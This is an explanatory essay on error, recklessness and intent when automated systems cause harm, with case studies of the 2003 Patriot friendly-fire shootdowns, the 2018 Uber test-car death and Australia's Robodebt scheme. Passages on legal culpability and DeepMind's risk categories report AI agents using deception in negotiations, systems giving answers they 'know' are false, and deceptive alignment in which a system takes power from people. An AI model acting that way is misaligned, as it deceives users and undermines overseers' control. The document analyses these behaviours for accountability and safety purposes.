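# Error or intent: how automated systems cause harm in high-stakes decisions

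## What separates error, recklessness and intent

Automated systems contribute to decisions that can kill people, ruin them or start a war. Some are simple automation, such as a fixed rule or a sensor that trips a switch. Others are artificial intelligence (AI), software that gets most of its behaviour from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. When such a system helps cause a disaster, people want to know whether someone made a mistake or intended the harm. The answer affects blame and punishment, as well as prevention, because improving a sensor won't stop deliberate sabotage.

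Suppose a hospital pump that automatically doses a patient with a painkiller delivers a fatal overdose. The pump's flow sensor may have given a faulty reading that nobody had reason to expect. The maker may have warned the hospital that the sensor drifts, and a manager may have read the warning but kept the pumps running because replacements were expensive. Or a nurse who wanted the patient dead may have programmed the dose. The three cases involve the same patient, drug and machine but differ in what people knew and wanted, and an engineer who takes the pump apart will find little evidence of either.

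### The legal ladder

Criminal law has long graded the differences between error, recklessness and intent. A widely used version is the *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal statutes published in 1962 by the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges. The code defines four kinds of culpability. A pure accident falls below all four, and the code holds nobody guilty for one, except in some minor and specially defined offences.

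| Rung | State of mind | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | The person neither saw the risk nor should have seen it | A sensor fails in a way that no reasonable check would catch |
| Negligence | The person should have been aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk | A technician forgets the yearly calibration and never thinks of the danger |
| Recklessness | The person is aware of such a risk and consciously disregards it | A manager reads the warning and keeps the pumps running |
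| Knowledge | The person is aware that the harm is practically certain | An executive ships a batch that is practically certain to kill patients, wanting only the sales |
| Intention (the code's word is "purpose") | The harm is the person's conscious object | A nurse programs a fatal dose in order to kill |

Negligence and recklessness are closer than they sound. Under the code both require a gross departure from how a reasonable or law-abiding person would behave, and what separates them is awareness. A good deal hangs on it. Where a criminal statute names no state of mind, the code's default is that recklessness is enough for guilt and negligence is not. (Civil law sets a lower bar: a person who behaves as a reasonable person would not can owe damages whatever he or she actually knew.)

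The two more serious mental states, intent and knowledge, differ in whether a person wants the harm or only expects it. LawShelf, a legal education site, gives the example of a woman who puts a bomb on an aircraft to kill two of the hundred people on board. She kills those two intentionally and the other ninety-eight knowingly, because she did not want them to die but knew that they would. The code also treats a person as knowing a fact if they are aware of a high probability that it exists, unless they actually believe that it does not. This rule covers people who deliberately avoid confirming the fact, which lawyers call wilful blindness.

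Outside court, broader categories are often enough. A competence failure is harm that occurs because a system, or the people using it, did the task badly, and nobody wanted the outcome. This includes both accidents and negligence. Malicious intent means that somebody wanted the harm or knowingly accepted it as a means, as the bomber accepted the loss of the whole aircraft. Recklessness falls between the two and is the hardest to classify, because a reckless person can truthfully deny having wanted anyone hurt.

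### Whose error, and whose intent

Different parties to the same disaster may bear different degrees of fault. The pump malfunctioned, the nurse on duty had no reason to suspect a problem, the hospital was reckless, and the maker had at least sent a warning. So the question of error or intent needs a separate answer for the machine, its operators, the organisation that deployed it and its makers.

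The law does not treat a machine as a person. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, worry that if liability depends on intention, people could escape it by using an AI program. They propose that the law presume such programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what they do, and that it hold the people who design, deploy and use them to a standard of reasonable care, even where a human acting alone would be liable only for recklessness or worse. These rules would settle who is liable, but they would not establish what anyone knew, which is what distinguishes an error from recklessness.

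A machine can have intent in a looser sense. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, define intentionality as a pattern of behaviour, without any claim about consciousness. They propose scoring a system from 0 to 4 on each of five features: purpose, foresight, self-initiated action, persistence over time, and coherence between means and ends. The average would guide how much human oversight the system needs. They have not yet tested the scale. Their diagnosis of the legal problem is more useful than the scale. When a long chain of automated steps causes harm, the developer may lack the guilty state of mind, the user may be too far removed from the decision, and the system cannot bear legal duties, which can leave nobody responsible.

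Operators are hard to hold responsible for negligence because negligence requires that the harm was foreseeable. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out tasks on its own, may make hundreds of decisions after a single instruction, and the operator cannot foresee them all. According to the paper, this defence will probably weaken as the typical failures of agents become common knowledge.

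An organisation's culpability depends mainly on its decision to deploy the system. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) rejects machine guilt because punishment presupposes something that people can meaningfully blame. It instead applies recklessness to whoever released the system. A company has no mind either, but courts already convict companies based on what the organisation knew and how it made its decisions. Gervais and Nay also ran experiments in which AI agents kept pursuing their goals through repeated failures and used deception in negotiations to get their way. They argue that, with such results published, a company that deploys an agent in finance or health care without safeguards will find it harder and harder to claim ignorance.

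The argument has a gap because recklessness requires actual awareness, and a published experiment shows only what the company could have known, which is the test for negligence. Gervais and Nay partly fill this gap with wilful blindness, arguing that a court may infer that a company knew enough if it could have stress-tested its system and chose not to. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) similarly treats deploying a high-stakes AI system with no validation procedure at all as evidence of recklessness. Its example of negligence is a medical diagnosis system trained mainly on data from one demographic group.

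In rare cases, the goal built into a system can help to show what its developer had in mind. According to *Operational Agency* (2026), a reward function (the formula that scores a system's behaviour in training) that explicitly rewards getting round copyright protection is direct evidence that the developer intended infringement. A broad goal, such as maximising user engagement whatever the consequences, points instead to recklessness or negligence when harmful content is a foreseeable result.

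### Google DeepMind's four categories

AI developers tend to sort harms by what would prevent them. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe how Google DeepMind plans to handle severe risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI). They define AGI as AI that performs as well as the best one per cent of skilled adults on most non-physical tasks. They name four areas of risk.

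Misuse occurs when a user deliberately gets an AI system to cause harm against the developer's intent, as a hacker might in attacking critical infrastructure. Misalignment occurs when the AI system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. For example, it might give confident answers that stand up to human scrutiny while "knowing" that they are false. A mistake occurs when the system causes harm without knowing that its output would do so. For example, an AI agent running a power grid could overload a transmission line and cause a blackout because it did not know the line needed maintenance. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, where changing one person's behaviour or one system's safety controls would not have prevented the harm.

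Misalignment and mistake differ only in whether the system "knew" its output would cause harm. Shah and colleagues judge this by whether the reason for the harmful output was intrinsic or extrinsic. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the AI system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the system or its training. The system need not be able to put the factor into words. It is enough that researchers could train a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity, to detect it. An extrinsic reason lies in surroundings the system had no information about.

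In their example, an AI tells a joke about death that would normally be funny, but the user is at a funeral and the AI has not been told. The joke is a mistake because the harm comes from a circumstance the AI did not know about. If the user had mentioned the funeral and the AI had joked anyway because its training rewarded jokes on every occasion, the same joke would cause the same hurt, but the cause would lie inside the system and the case would count as misalignment.

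"Knowing" in this sense is much broader than knowledge in criminal law. A lending model that turns down minority applicants at a disproportionate rate counts as misaligned if some part of it responds to their protected status, though few people would call the model malicious. The most extreme case in the same category is what Shah and colleagues call deceptive alignment, in which a system pursues a long-term goal that people do not share, knows this, and deliberately takes power away from them to reach it. Only this extreme case resembles intent in the everyday sense. A finding of misalignment therefore places the cause in the system or its training but does not establish how purposeful the behaviour was.

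The four areas overlap, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, and some critics think that any split between accident and misuse draws attention away from deeper causes. The scheme is also hard to use for assigning responsibility. If the pump were an AI system, the hospital manager who ignored the warning would have no obvious place in the scheme. He wanted no harm, so he did not misuse the system, and the system's own failure may well have been a mistake. The deploying organisation's recklessness would then be classed as a mistake, the mildest-sounding category. Shah and colleagues come close to recognising this problem when they name military use as one of two settings where mistakes could most plausibly cause severe harm. They note that competitive pressure there could lead to deployment despite the risks. Deploying a system despite a known and unjustifiable risk would be reckless under the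 *Model Penal Code*.

Otherwise they leave mistakes out of their plan, because they expect testing and other ordinary safety engineering to keep mistakes in check. That judgement concerns harm large enough to significantly damage humanity, but a mistake can easily kill one person or a few hundred.

### Too capable, or not capable enough

The popular saying "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence" comes from the physicist Stephen Hawking, who was answering questions from the public on Reddit in 2015. *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reproduces the exchange, and The Independent's news report *Stephen Hawking* gives the same wording.

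A teacher of AI told Hawking that talk of evil machines was overblown and that the real danger was "edge case unpredictability", the tendency of complex and poorly understood code to go wrong in unusual situations. Hawking agreed that the press had misrepresented such warnings, but he described a different danger. A superintelligent system would be extremely good at reaching its goals, and people would suffer if those goals did not match human ones. He compared people to ants whose hill an engineer floods for a hydroelectric project, without any ill will toward the ants.

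The teacher feared systems that are not capable enough, while Hawking feared systems that are too capable. Neither danger involves malice, and "competence" can refer to either, so the saying is easy to misapply. A missile battery that misidentifies an aircraft has a competence problem, but not the one Hawking meant. His is better called misdirected competence, meaning harm from a system that pursues the wrong goal well.

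The opposite shortage appears in a recent dispute described in the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, refused to give the US Defense Department unrestricted access to the company's models. He said this was partly because today's most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons.

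The two problems also call for different remedies. Shah and colleagues observe that mistakes come from a lack of capability or information, so a more capable system should make fewer of them. Greater capability does not fix a system with the wrong goal and may increase the damage it does.

### Who really decides

Decision authority is the power to cause an action. A person can hold it formally, by rank or law. A person or a machine can also hold it in practice, because nobody checks the output before it takes effect.

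People usually describe a human's share of that authority by the human's position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system senses, selects and acts. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report on autonomous weapons written with a clinic at Harvard Law School, separates three positions. With a human in the loop, the weapon delivers force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while an operator supervises and can override it. With the human out of the loop, it selects targets and delivers force without human input. The same terms apply outside the military to systems in which a human must approve each action, can only interrupt, or takes no part.

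US policy defines these positions slightly differently. Under the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, a human is in the loop when the weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). That includes some "fire and forget" missiles, which use autonomous functions to reach a target that a human has identified. So "in the loop" may describe someone who approves what a machine proposes, or someone who picks the target and leaves the weapon to reach it.

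The label also doesn't show whether the human has any real influence. Human Rights Watch counts a weapon with an overseer as fully autonomous if the supervision is so limited that the human is effectively out of the loop. It quotes Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer and supporter of autonomous weapons, who wrote that oversight would be ineffective if the operator were "merely a rubber stamp".

The problem is most acute with decision-support systems, software that recommends or ranks options while a human formally decides. How much authority the human has in practice depends on automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine says and overlook what it does not flag. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of automated advice in hiring, uses a definition from Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as a shortcut instead of seeking information themselves. The bias can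 lead to errors of omission, as when a nurse misses an overdose because the pump sounded no alarm, and errors of commission, as when a nurse follows the pump's recommended dose although the patient's chart contradicts it. Doctors are susceptible too, according to a randomised trial of AI-assisted diagnosis cited in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*.

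*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act describes automation bias as a possible tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output, particularly when the system provides information or recommendations for human decisions. In law, an operator who over-relies in this way may be guilty only of an error. An organisation that knows its operators approve nearly everything, and still counts their approval as a safeguard, is closer to recklessness.

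### Four questions for every case

Four questions help to classify a case as error, recklessness or intent. The first is who held authority, on paper and in practice. Often one person holds it on paper while another person, or sometimes a machine, holds it in practice.

When an automated system causes harm, the fault may lie in a sensor, a training set, a rule, a person's attention or the goal itself. Sometimes there is no technical fault because the system did what its owners set it to do.

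Who knew, and when? A dated warning in somebody's inbox can move an organisation from negligence to recklessness, whatever the machine did.

Findings from a court or commission that can compel witnesses and documents are stronger evidence than an anonymous account or an official denial. Safety investigators usually look for causes and do not rule on guilt, so intent cannot be ruled out just because their report doesn't mention it.

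## Machines that could act under a human supervisor: Patriot in 2003 and the Uber test car in 2018

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two aircraft from their own side, killing three airmen. In March 2018, a self-driving test car run by Uber, the ride-hailing company, killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Both machines could act by themselves under human supervision. Nothing in the official investigators' published findings suggests that anyone wanted the deaths. But the organisations behind the machines already knew a good deal about the dangers, which bears on whether the deaths resulted from accident, negligence or recklessness.

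### How a Patriot battery decides to fire

A Patriot battery has a radar, several missile launchers and a control station, where a small crew watches the objects the radar is following, called tracks. Software compares each track's flight profile with stored criteria and labels the track as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or another kind of threat. People wrote those criteria in advance, so the Patriot of 2003 was automation, not AI.

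*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the system's two modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only after an operator authorises the shot, so a human is "in the loop". In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so the human is only "on the loop". John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, found in early studies that the automatic mode was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft. Its logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system designed to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, in crowded air where objects are far easier to mistake for one another.

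When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance to units was not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic against Iraq's Scuds because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage each step of an interception. Hawley recalls anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, but none was shot down, and he says the Army came home complacent. In 1992 he wrote an unpublished paper on the hazards of automated air defence and urged caution on the people who developed the system and its training, but he "got nowhere". The Army later lowered the experience level of its crews and cut their training.

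### A Tornado that looked like a missile

At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile hit it at just under 18,000 feet. The pilot and navigator died instantly. The battery's crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their radar display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, was coming straight at them. They queried the track's identity, got no answer and fired in self-defence.

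The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry. The stored criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and a Tornado starting its descent met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and reflected the known threat from Iraq.

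The next safeguard was identification friend or foe (IFF), a system in which a ground station sends a radio query and equipment on the aircraft replies automatically. Coalition aircraft could reply in an encrypted mode, Mode 4, or an unencrypted one, Mode 1. That night the battery sent its Mode 4 query, but the Tornado did not respond, and the board found no firm evidence that it had answered any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure in the aircraft's IFF equipment, which might not have triggered a warning in the cockpit. Mode 1 could have served as a second check, but the battery had not loaded the codes. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. These limited communications may have made the codes harder to obtain, and they left the crew with a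 less complete picture of friendly air traffic than better-connected units had.

The crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the software would probably have relabelled it. But the Army taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and gave them little practice at spotting false alarms. According to the British account, the crew made the decision to launch, so they formally held the authority. However, they had little time, one display and no independent source to check it against, so much of the real authority lay with the people who had chosen the criteria.

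US Central Command, which ran the war, gave a simpler explanation. Its investigators attributed the misidentification to the failed IFF equipment on the Tornado and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Nobody faced charges or discipline. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules of engagement, but it found the rules too weak to protect friendly aircraft. It also criticised flight procedures that took no account of where the Patriot batteries stood. The British explanation is more useful because some IFF equipment is bound to fail across thousands of flights, and a sound air-defence system has to allow for that.

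### Two accounts of the Navy jet

Ten days later a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a 30-year-old US Navy pilot, as he flew his F/A-18 back from a mission over Iraq. UPI (2003) reported that in his last email home he had named avoiding American Patriot missiles as one of his top concerns.

Central Command released a summary of its investigation 20 months later. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the air-defence command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later a second battery also mistook the jet for a missile and concluded that the battery itself was the target. Each unit's report made the others more confident, and the command centre ordered two missiles launched. But batteries running the same kind of radar and software are not independent checks,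 so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed. The summary did not explain why all three mistook the jet for a missile.

Hawley, whom the Army asked in 2004 to help assess what had gone wrong, gives a different account. After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted targets checked again before any shot. They left the system in automatic mode but had units keep their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April electromagnetic interference produced a false track that the software labelled as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion level ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first launcher available fired. As the interceptor neared its supposed target, it switched on its own seeker, which detected White's jet instead of a ballistic missile.

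The accounts disagree about whether anyone meant to fire. Central Command says people misidentified an aircraft and ordered an attack on it. Hawley says the track did not correspond to any real object, and that the person whose order caused the shot did not intend to fire. If he is right, the precaution that commanders adopted after the first accident helped to cause the second, because it turned a routine preparatory order into a command to fire. His version does explain where the supposed missile came from, but it is one man's account, published 14 years later, and the full investigation file would be better evidence.

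The two sources also differ on discipline. Hawley reports that an Army board recommended formally reprimanding the tactical director for failing to abort the missile in flight, a recommendation Hawley thought unfair. Central Command's spokeswoman told The Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted.

### Why a rare error was still too common

The high ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles best explains why Patriot was so dangerous to its own side. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reported that coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, or individual flights, in about 30 days, while Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. That is more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile engaged.

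If the software detected all nine missiles and mislabelled only one in a thousand of the 41,000 friendly flights, the crews would see nine true alarms and 41 false ones. The software would be right about 99.9 per cent of friendly flights, yet 82 per cent of its alarms would be false. Statisticians call this a base-rate effect. When the thing being detected is very rare, even a small error rate among everything else can produce more false alarms than true ones.

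With *f* as the fraction of friendly flights mislabelled, the share of alarms that are false is 41,000*f* ÷ (41,000*f* + 9).

| Friendly flights mislabelled | False alarms | True alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 9 | 98% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 82% |
| 1 in 4,556 | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| 1 in 20,500 | 2 | 9 | 18% |

The bottom row matches the Patriot crews' actual engagements, nine of enemy missiles and two of friendly aircraft. The other rows are illustrations, because the published accounts do not give the number of false tracks on which crews held their fire. Still, an operator whose system mislabels one flight in a thousand should assume that each alarm is probably a friendly aircraft, whereas the Army trained its operators to assume that it was probably an enemy.

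The same software would have been much safer in a war with more incoming missiles. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles instead of nine, an error rate of one in a thousand would still have produced 41 false alarms, but these would have been only about 4 per cent of the 941 alarms. The Defense Science Board similarly observed that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks and was a poor match for Iraq. The share of false alarms could be even higher for anti-radiation missiles, which is how Patriot classified the Tornado it shot down, because if an enemy fires none, every such alarm is false, however accurate the software.

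Counting flights also understates the problem, because several batteries might track the same aircraft. About 60 Patriot units took part. If each had observed every flight once, they would have made nearly 2.5 million observations, and an error rate of one in a million would have been enough to produce two or three mistakes.

### What the Army knew

The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 identification had "performed very poorly" in Iraq, which did not greatly surprise it because many training exercises had shown the same thing. The board remained puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix the problem. Together with Hawley's warnings, these findings make it hard to call the shootdowns pure accidents, at least at the level of the organisation.

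It is less clear whether these decisions were reckless, because recklessness also requires an unjustifiable risk, and there was a justification for using automatic mode. By the Board's count, Patriot crews certainly or very probably intercepted eight of the nine missiles, and probably intercepted the ninth. None of the missiles hurt anyone or did any damage. Commanders who feared chemical warheads had good reason to want a fast defence. It is harder to justify leaving a known identification fault unrepaired and sending less experienced crews to supervise the system, since neither made anyone safer. Negligence by the institution fits the public evidence best. A finding of recklessness would need proof that particular officials understood the danger to friendly aircraft and went ahead regardless.

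Afterwards, the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, forbade them to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. The units fired no more missiles during the invasion. The Army later added similar incidents to its training and taught crews to question the software's labels. But according to Hawley, it did not lengthen training substantially, and the same kinds of mistakes still occurred in operational tests.

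People can also make the fatal mistake when the machine has the data right, unlike in the Tornado case, where the crew accepted a wrong label from the software. On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded the airliner climbing, but members of the crew, who were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, misread the data and reported that it was descending towards them. The captain ordered the attack. The software's designers may still share responsibility when people misread a display under pressure. In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) uses both the *Vincennes* and the Patriot shootdowns to support a theory that flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software contribute to military accidents.

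### Five and a half seconds in Tempe

The Uber car was a Volvo XC90 with an experimental driving system added by the company's Advanced Technologies Group. The system used radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Unlike Patriot, it counts as AI, because developing such driving systems relies on machine learning. But much of what went wrong came from rules that engineers had deliberately chosen.

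The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's own data. On the evening of 18 March 2018, Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe at a place with no crosswalk. The car was driving itself at about 45 miles an hour, with an operator, Rafaela Vasquez, in the driver's seat. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

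| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's label for Herzberg | Software's prediction or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | First detection, by radar; no predicted path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (unknown object) | Treats her as stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Treats her as stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Predicts movement along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the same two predictions |
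| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Treats her as stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Predicts movement along the next lane to the left |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Treats her as stationary and partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Recognises an emergency; withholds braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | None recorded | Vasquez turns the steering wheel |

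The sensors detected Herzberg in time, but the software never determined that she was crossing the road. To recognize that an object is crossing, a system has to compare its current position with its earlier ones. Uber's software discarded an object's past positions whenever it changed the object's label, so each new label made Herzberg a new object with no history. The software then assumed that unknown objects were stationary and that vehicles and bicycles would travel along their lane. It also was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The car slowed slightly before the emergency only because of a planned right turn.

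Uber had designed the software to hold off braking for one second after it recognised an emergency, while it checked whether the hazard was real and gave the operator a chance to act. It did not warn the operator that this second had begun. Uber had also capped automatic braking at 7 metres per second squared, about 0.71 times the acceleration of gravity, although the car could brake harder than that on this road. If braking within the cap could still prevent a collision after the delay, the system braked. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gently, even if braking hard would have made the crash less severe.

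By a rough calculation, Herzberg was then about 22 metres ahead, and the car needed about 27 metres to stop from 43 miles an hour at the capped braking rate, even if the brakes reached full strength at once.

Uber introduced the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. Waiting to confirm an alarm reduces that risk, but the system may then respond too late to a real threat. Patriot's designers had faced the same trade-off and chosen faster action, at the risk of attacking when there was no threat. The NTSB accepted that a delay might be technically reasonable in an experimental system if something else protected the public during the delay.

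Volvo had built the car with collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. After the crash, Volvo simulated how its system would have responded to 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The car avoided her in 17 of them and slowed to below 10 miles an hour before impact in the other three. Volvo had an interest in a good result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. But when Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash with a dummy on a closed course, a standard Volvo also either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before impact.

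### The operator and the company

That left Vasquez as the main safeguard. Video showed her looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. Records showed that her phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. Her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program on another phone while the show played on her personal one, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond.

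This inattention was foreseeable, because people are poor at watching for rare failures in a machine that usually works. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself. Uber had originally put two people in each car, one to watch the road and the other to record events, but switched to a single operator about five months before the crash. Uber said a new tablet had simplified the recording work and that using one operator let it run more cars.

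The company also had direct evidence that operators used their phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it identified 18 operators who had broken its phone policy, dismissed nine and retrained the rest. Every car had a camera pointed at the operator, but managers seldom checked the footage unless someone had reported a problem. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's. The company had no safety division and no formal safety plan. It trained operators to watch for people crossing in the middle of the road, but its software did not account for people crossing there.

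Uber fixed several of these problems within months. By December 2018 it had changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's braking could stay on, removed the one-second delay, made the software keep an object's past positions when its label changed, and restored the second operator. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the September 2018 version of the software began to brake more than four seconds before the point of impact, and the car missed Herzberg. Uber was by then testing at no more than 25 miles an hour, and it reported no rise in false alarms at that speed.

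The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of drugs, and Arizona's thin oversight of testing. These findings did not rank the parties by guilt, and federal law bars the use of the agency's accident reports in civil suits for damages.

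### Who faced prosecution

The Maricopa County prosecutor had worked with Uber before, so the case went to neighbouring Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. In March 2019, Yavapai's county attorney wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company (Polk, 2019). She gave no reasons, and the NTSB adopted its report only eight months later. Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family (*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, Arizona State Law Journal).

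Polk returned the file to Maricopa County, where prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car alone, and he said a death had been inevitable.

Arizona law defines endangerment as recklessly exposing another person to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury. Vasquez therefore admitted to a more culpable state of mind than the original charge required, though to a less serious offence. Recklessness seems a fair description of repeatedly looking away from the road while in charge of a moving car. Some of the same reasoning applies to Uber, which removed safeguards even though it knew that operators used phones and that pedestrians crossed between junctions. In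 its favour, Uber disciplined the operators it caught and had technical reasons for disabling Volvo's brakes. No court weighed these points, and only Vasquez, who had the least power over how the system worked, was convicted.

### Would people have done better?

Neither case shows that a human acting alone would have been safer. Friendly fire can happen without an automatic mode. In December 2024 the crew of the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a threat and shot it down as it prepared to land on its carrier. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the incident had many causes, some of them systemic. In early 2026 suspicion fell on a Kuwaiti fighter after American F-15Es crashed over Kuwait, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. Against ballistic missiles,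 people without automation would have little chance of hitting anything.

Crashes killed 36,560 people in the United States in 2018. The NTSB told a Senate committee that most of these deaths were directly linked to human mistakes or bad decisions, and that automated vehicles and collision-avoidance systems could significantly reduce the toll. The Volvo tests support that view, because once Vasquez had stopped watching, a simpler automated system that Uber had switched off had the best chance of saving Herzberg.

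Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves between September 2016 and the Tempe crash. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the Uber car. The Uber car hit something in only two, one of them after the operator had taken over to avoid an oncoming vehicle. These figures reflect the combined performance of the car and its operator, so they don't show how many crashes the operators prevented.

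Deaths are too rare to show quickly whether automated cars are safer than human drivers. Americans drive a little over three trillion miles a year, and in 2018 about one person died on the road for every 90 million miles driven. Uber's cars had covered the 11.2-mile Tempe route about 50,000 times, or some 560,000 miles, when one of them killed Herzberg. On its face that is far worse than the national rate, but a single death on one of several test routes cannot establish a rate. Claims of safety would also require far more driving. A fleet would need to drive about 270 million miles without a death before its operators could be 95 per cent confident that it kills less often than the average human driver.

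Injuries and minor crashes are more common, so companies that run driverless cars can compare those rates much sooner. A fair comparison needs human drivers on the same streets, at the same hours and in the same weather. It also has to allow for the many small collisions that people never report but a driverless car's sensors record. Even a good result would apply only to the software version and area tested. Uber's 2018 figures don't show how well today's driverless cars perform.

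## Robodebt: an unlawful calculation that officials kept running

Robodebt is the popular name for an Australian scheme that demanded repayments from current and former welfare recipients between 2015 and 2019. Its software applied a fixed rule to tax records and used no machine learning, so it was simple automation rather than AI. The software did what its designers intended, but the rule was wrong. Officials had more than four years to catch the mistake, whereas a Patriot crew had about a minute to catch one. Government lawyers had raised doubts about the rule before the scheme began.

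### How averaging creates a false debt

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Recipients reported those earnings to the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, while the tax office held a total for the whole year. Robodebt divided the yearly total equally among 26 fortnights and compared each share with what the recipient had reported, according to *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission's report on six people involved in the scheme. If the share was larger, the department inferred that the recipient had hidden income.

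Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends 13 fortnights on benefits with no earnings. She reports everything correctly. Her earnings for the year total A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight.

| Fortnights | Actual earnings | On benefit? | Averaged earnings | Apparent hidden income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 13 | A$2,000 each | No | A$1,000 each | Not relevant |
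| 14 to 26 | A$0 | Yes | A$1,000 each | A$1,000 each |

The calculation wrongly counts A$13,000 of income that she never had while on benefit. The size of the resulting debt depends on how quickly the benefit shrinks as income rises. For example, if the benefit was A$500 a fortnight and fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, an income of A$1,000 a fortnight would reduce it by A$450. Over 13 fortnights, that would make a debt of A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

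Averaging is accurate for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but people tend to claim benefits when their earnings fall, and the average then overstates their income. Students were especially exposed to this error because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide, according to *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an article in The Conversation by an expert who reported to the later public inquiry.

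### Silence counted as proof

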